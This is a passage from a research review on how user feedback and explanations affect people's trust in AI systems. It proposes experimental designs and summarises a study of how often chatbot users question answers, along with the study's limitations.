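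When the model is really updated, users' opinions may change because they gave feedback or because they saw the model improve. An extra group can separate these two causes. Each person in this group gives no feedback but receives the updates produced by another person's corrections. Both people see the same model improve, so any difference in their opinions must come from giving the feedback.

Longer studies are also necessary. The sessions in these experiments lasted minutes, while a loan officer may use the same system for years. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports that explanations didn't seem to help the analysts in its experiment. In interviews, the analysts said their normal work included regular performance reviews with examples of their mistakes. The paper suggests giving people a training period and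 a review before measuring anything. For a system that learns, the same approach would show whether people's corrections improve once they have seen how their earlier ones changed the system.

### How often people question chatbots in practice

Participants in most of these experiments had to respond to every case, whereas users of a product can ignore its explanations. Evidence on how users respond in practice comes mainly from chatbots and covers answers in general, not just explanations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 replies in which a user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer or offered a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.

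The 28.7% figure covers only answers that users replied to, so it isn't the share of all chatbot answers that people question. The records also don't show whether someone clicked a link or checked elsewhere. The users had shared their conversations publicly or agreed to their collection, and may not be typical. A language model classified the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of a sample that the model had labelled as checks or challenges, but nobody measured how many the model had missed.

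Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned the chatbot in about 71% or more of those replies. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) than in writing (5%). A developer who trains a model on users' corrections would therefore probably learn more about faulty code than faulty prose, and more from persistent users than from those who give up.

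Some chatbots display reasoning text, which is the closest thing to an explanation in these records. Users who questioned an answer with such text tended to dispute the answer in one of the two collections and to ask for support for it in the other. The collections cover different products and users, so this difference doesn't show what effect the text itself has. The records also don't show whether users' objections were right, or whether the chatbot handled the next similar case better. A product team could find out by recording when users open an explanation and what they change in it, then checking a sample of those changes and testing the updated model on similar cases.
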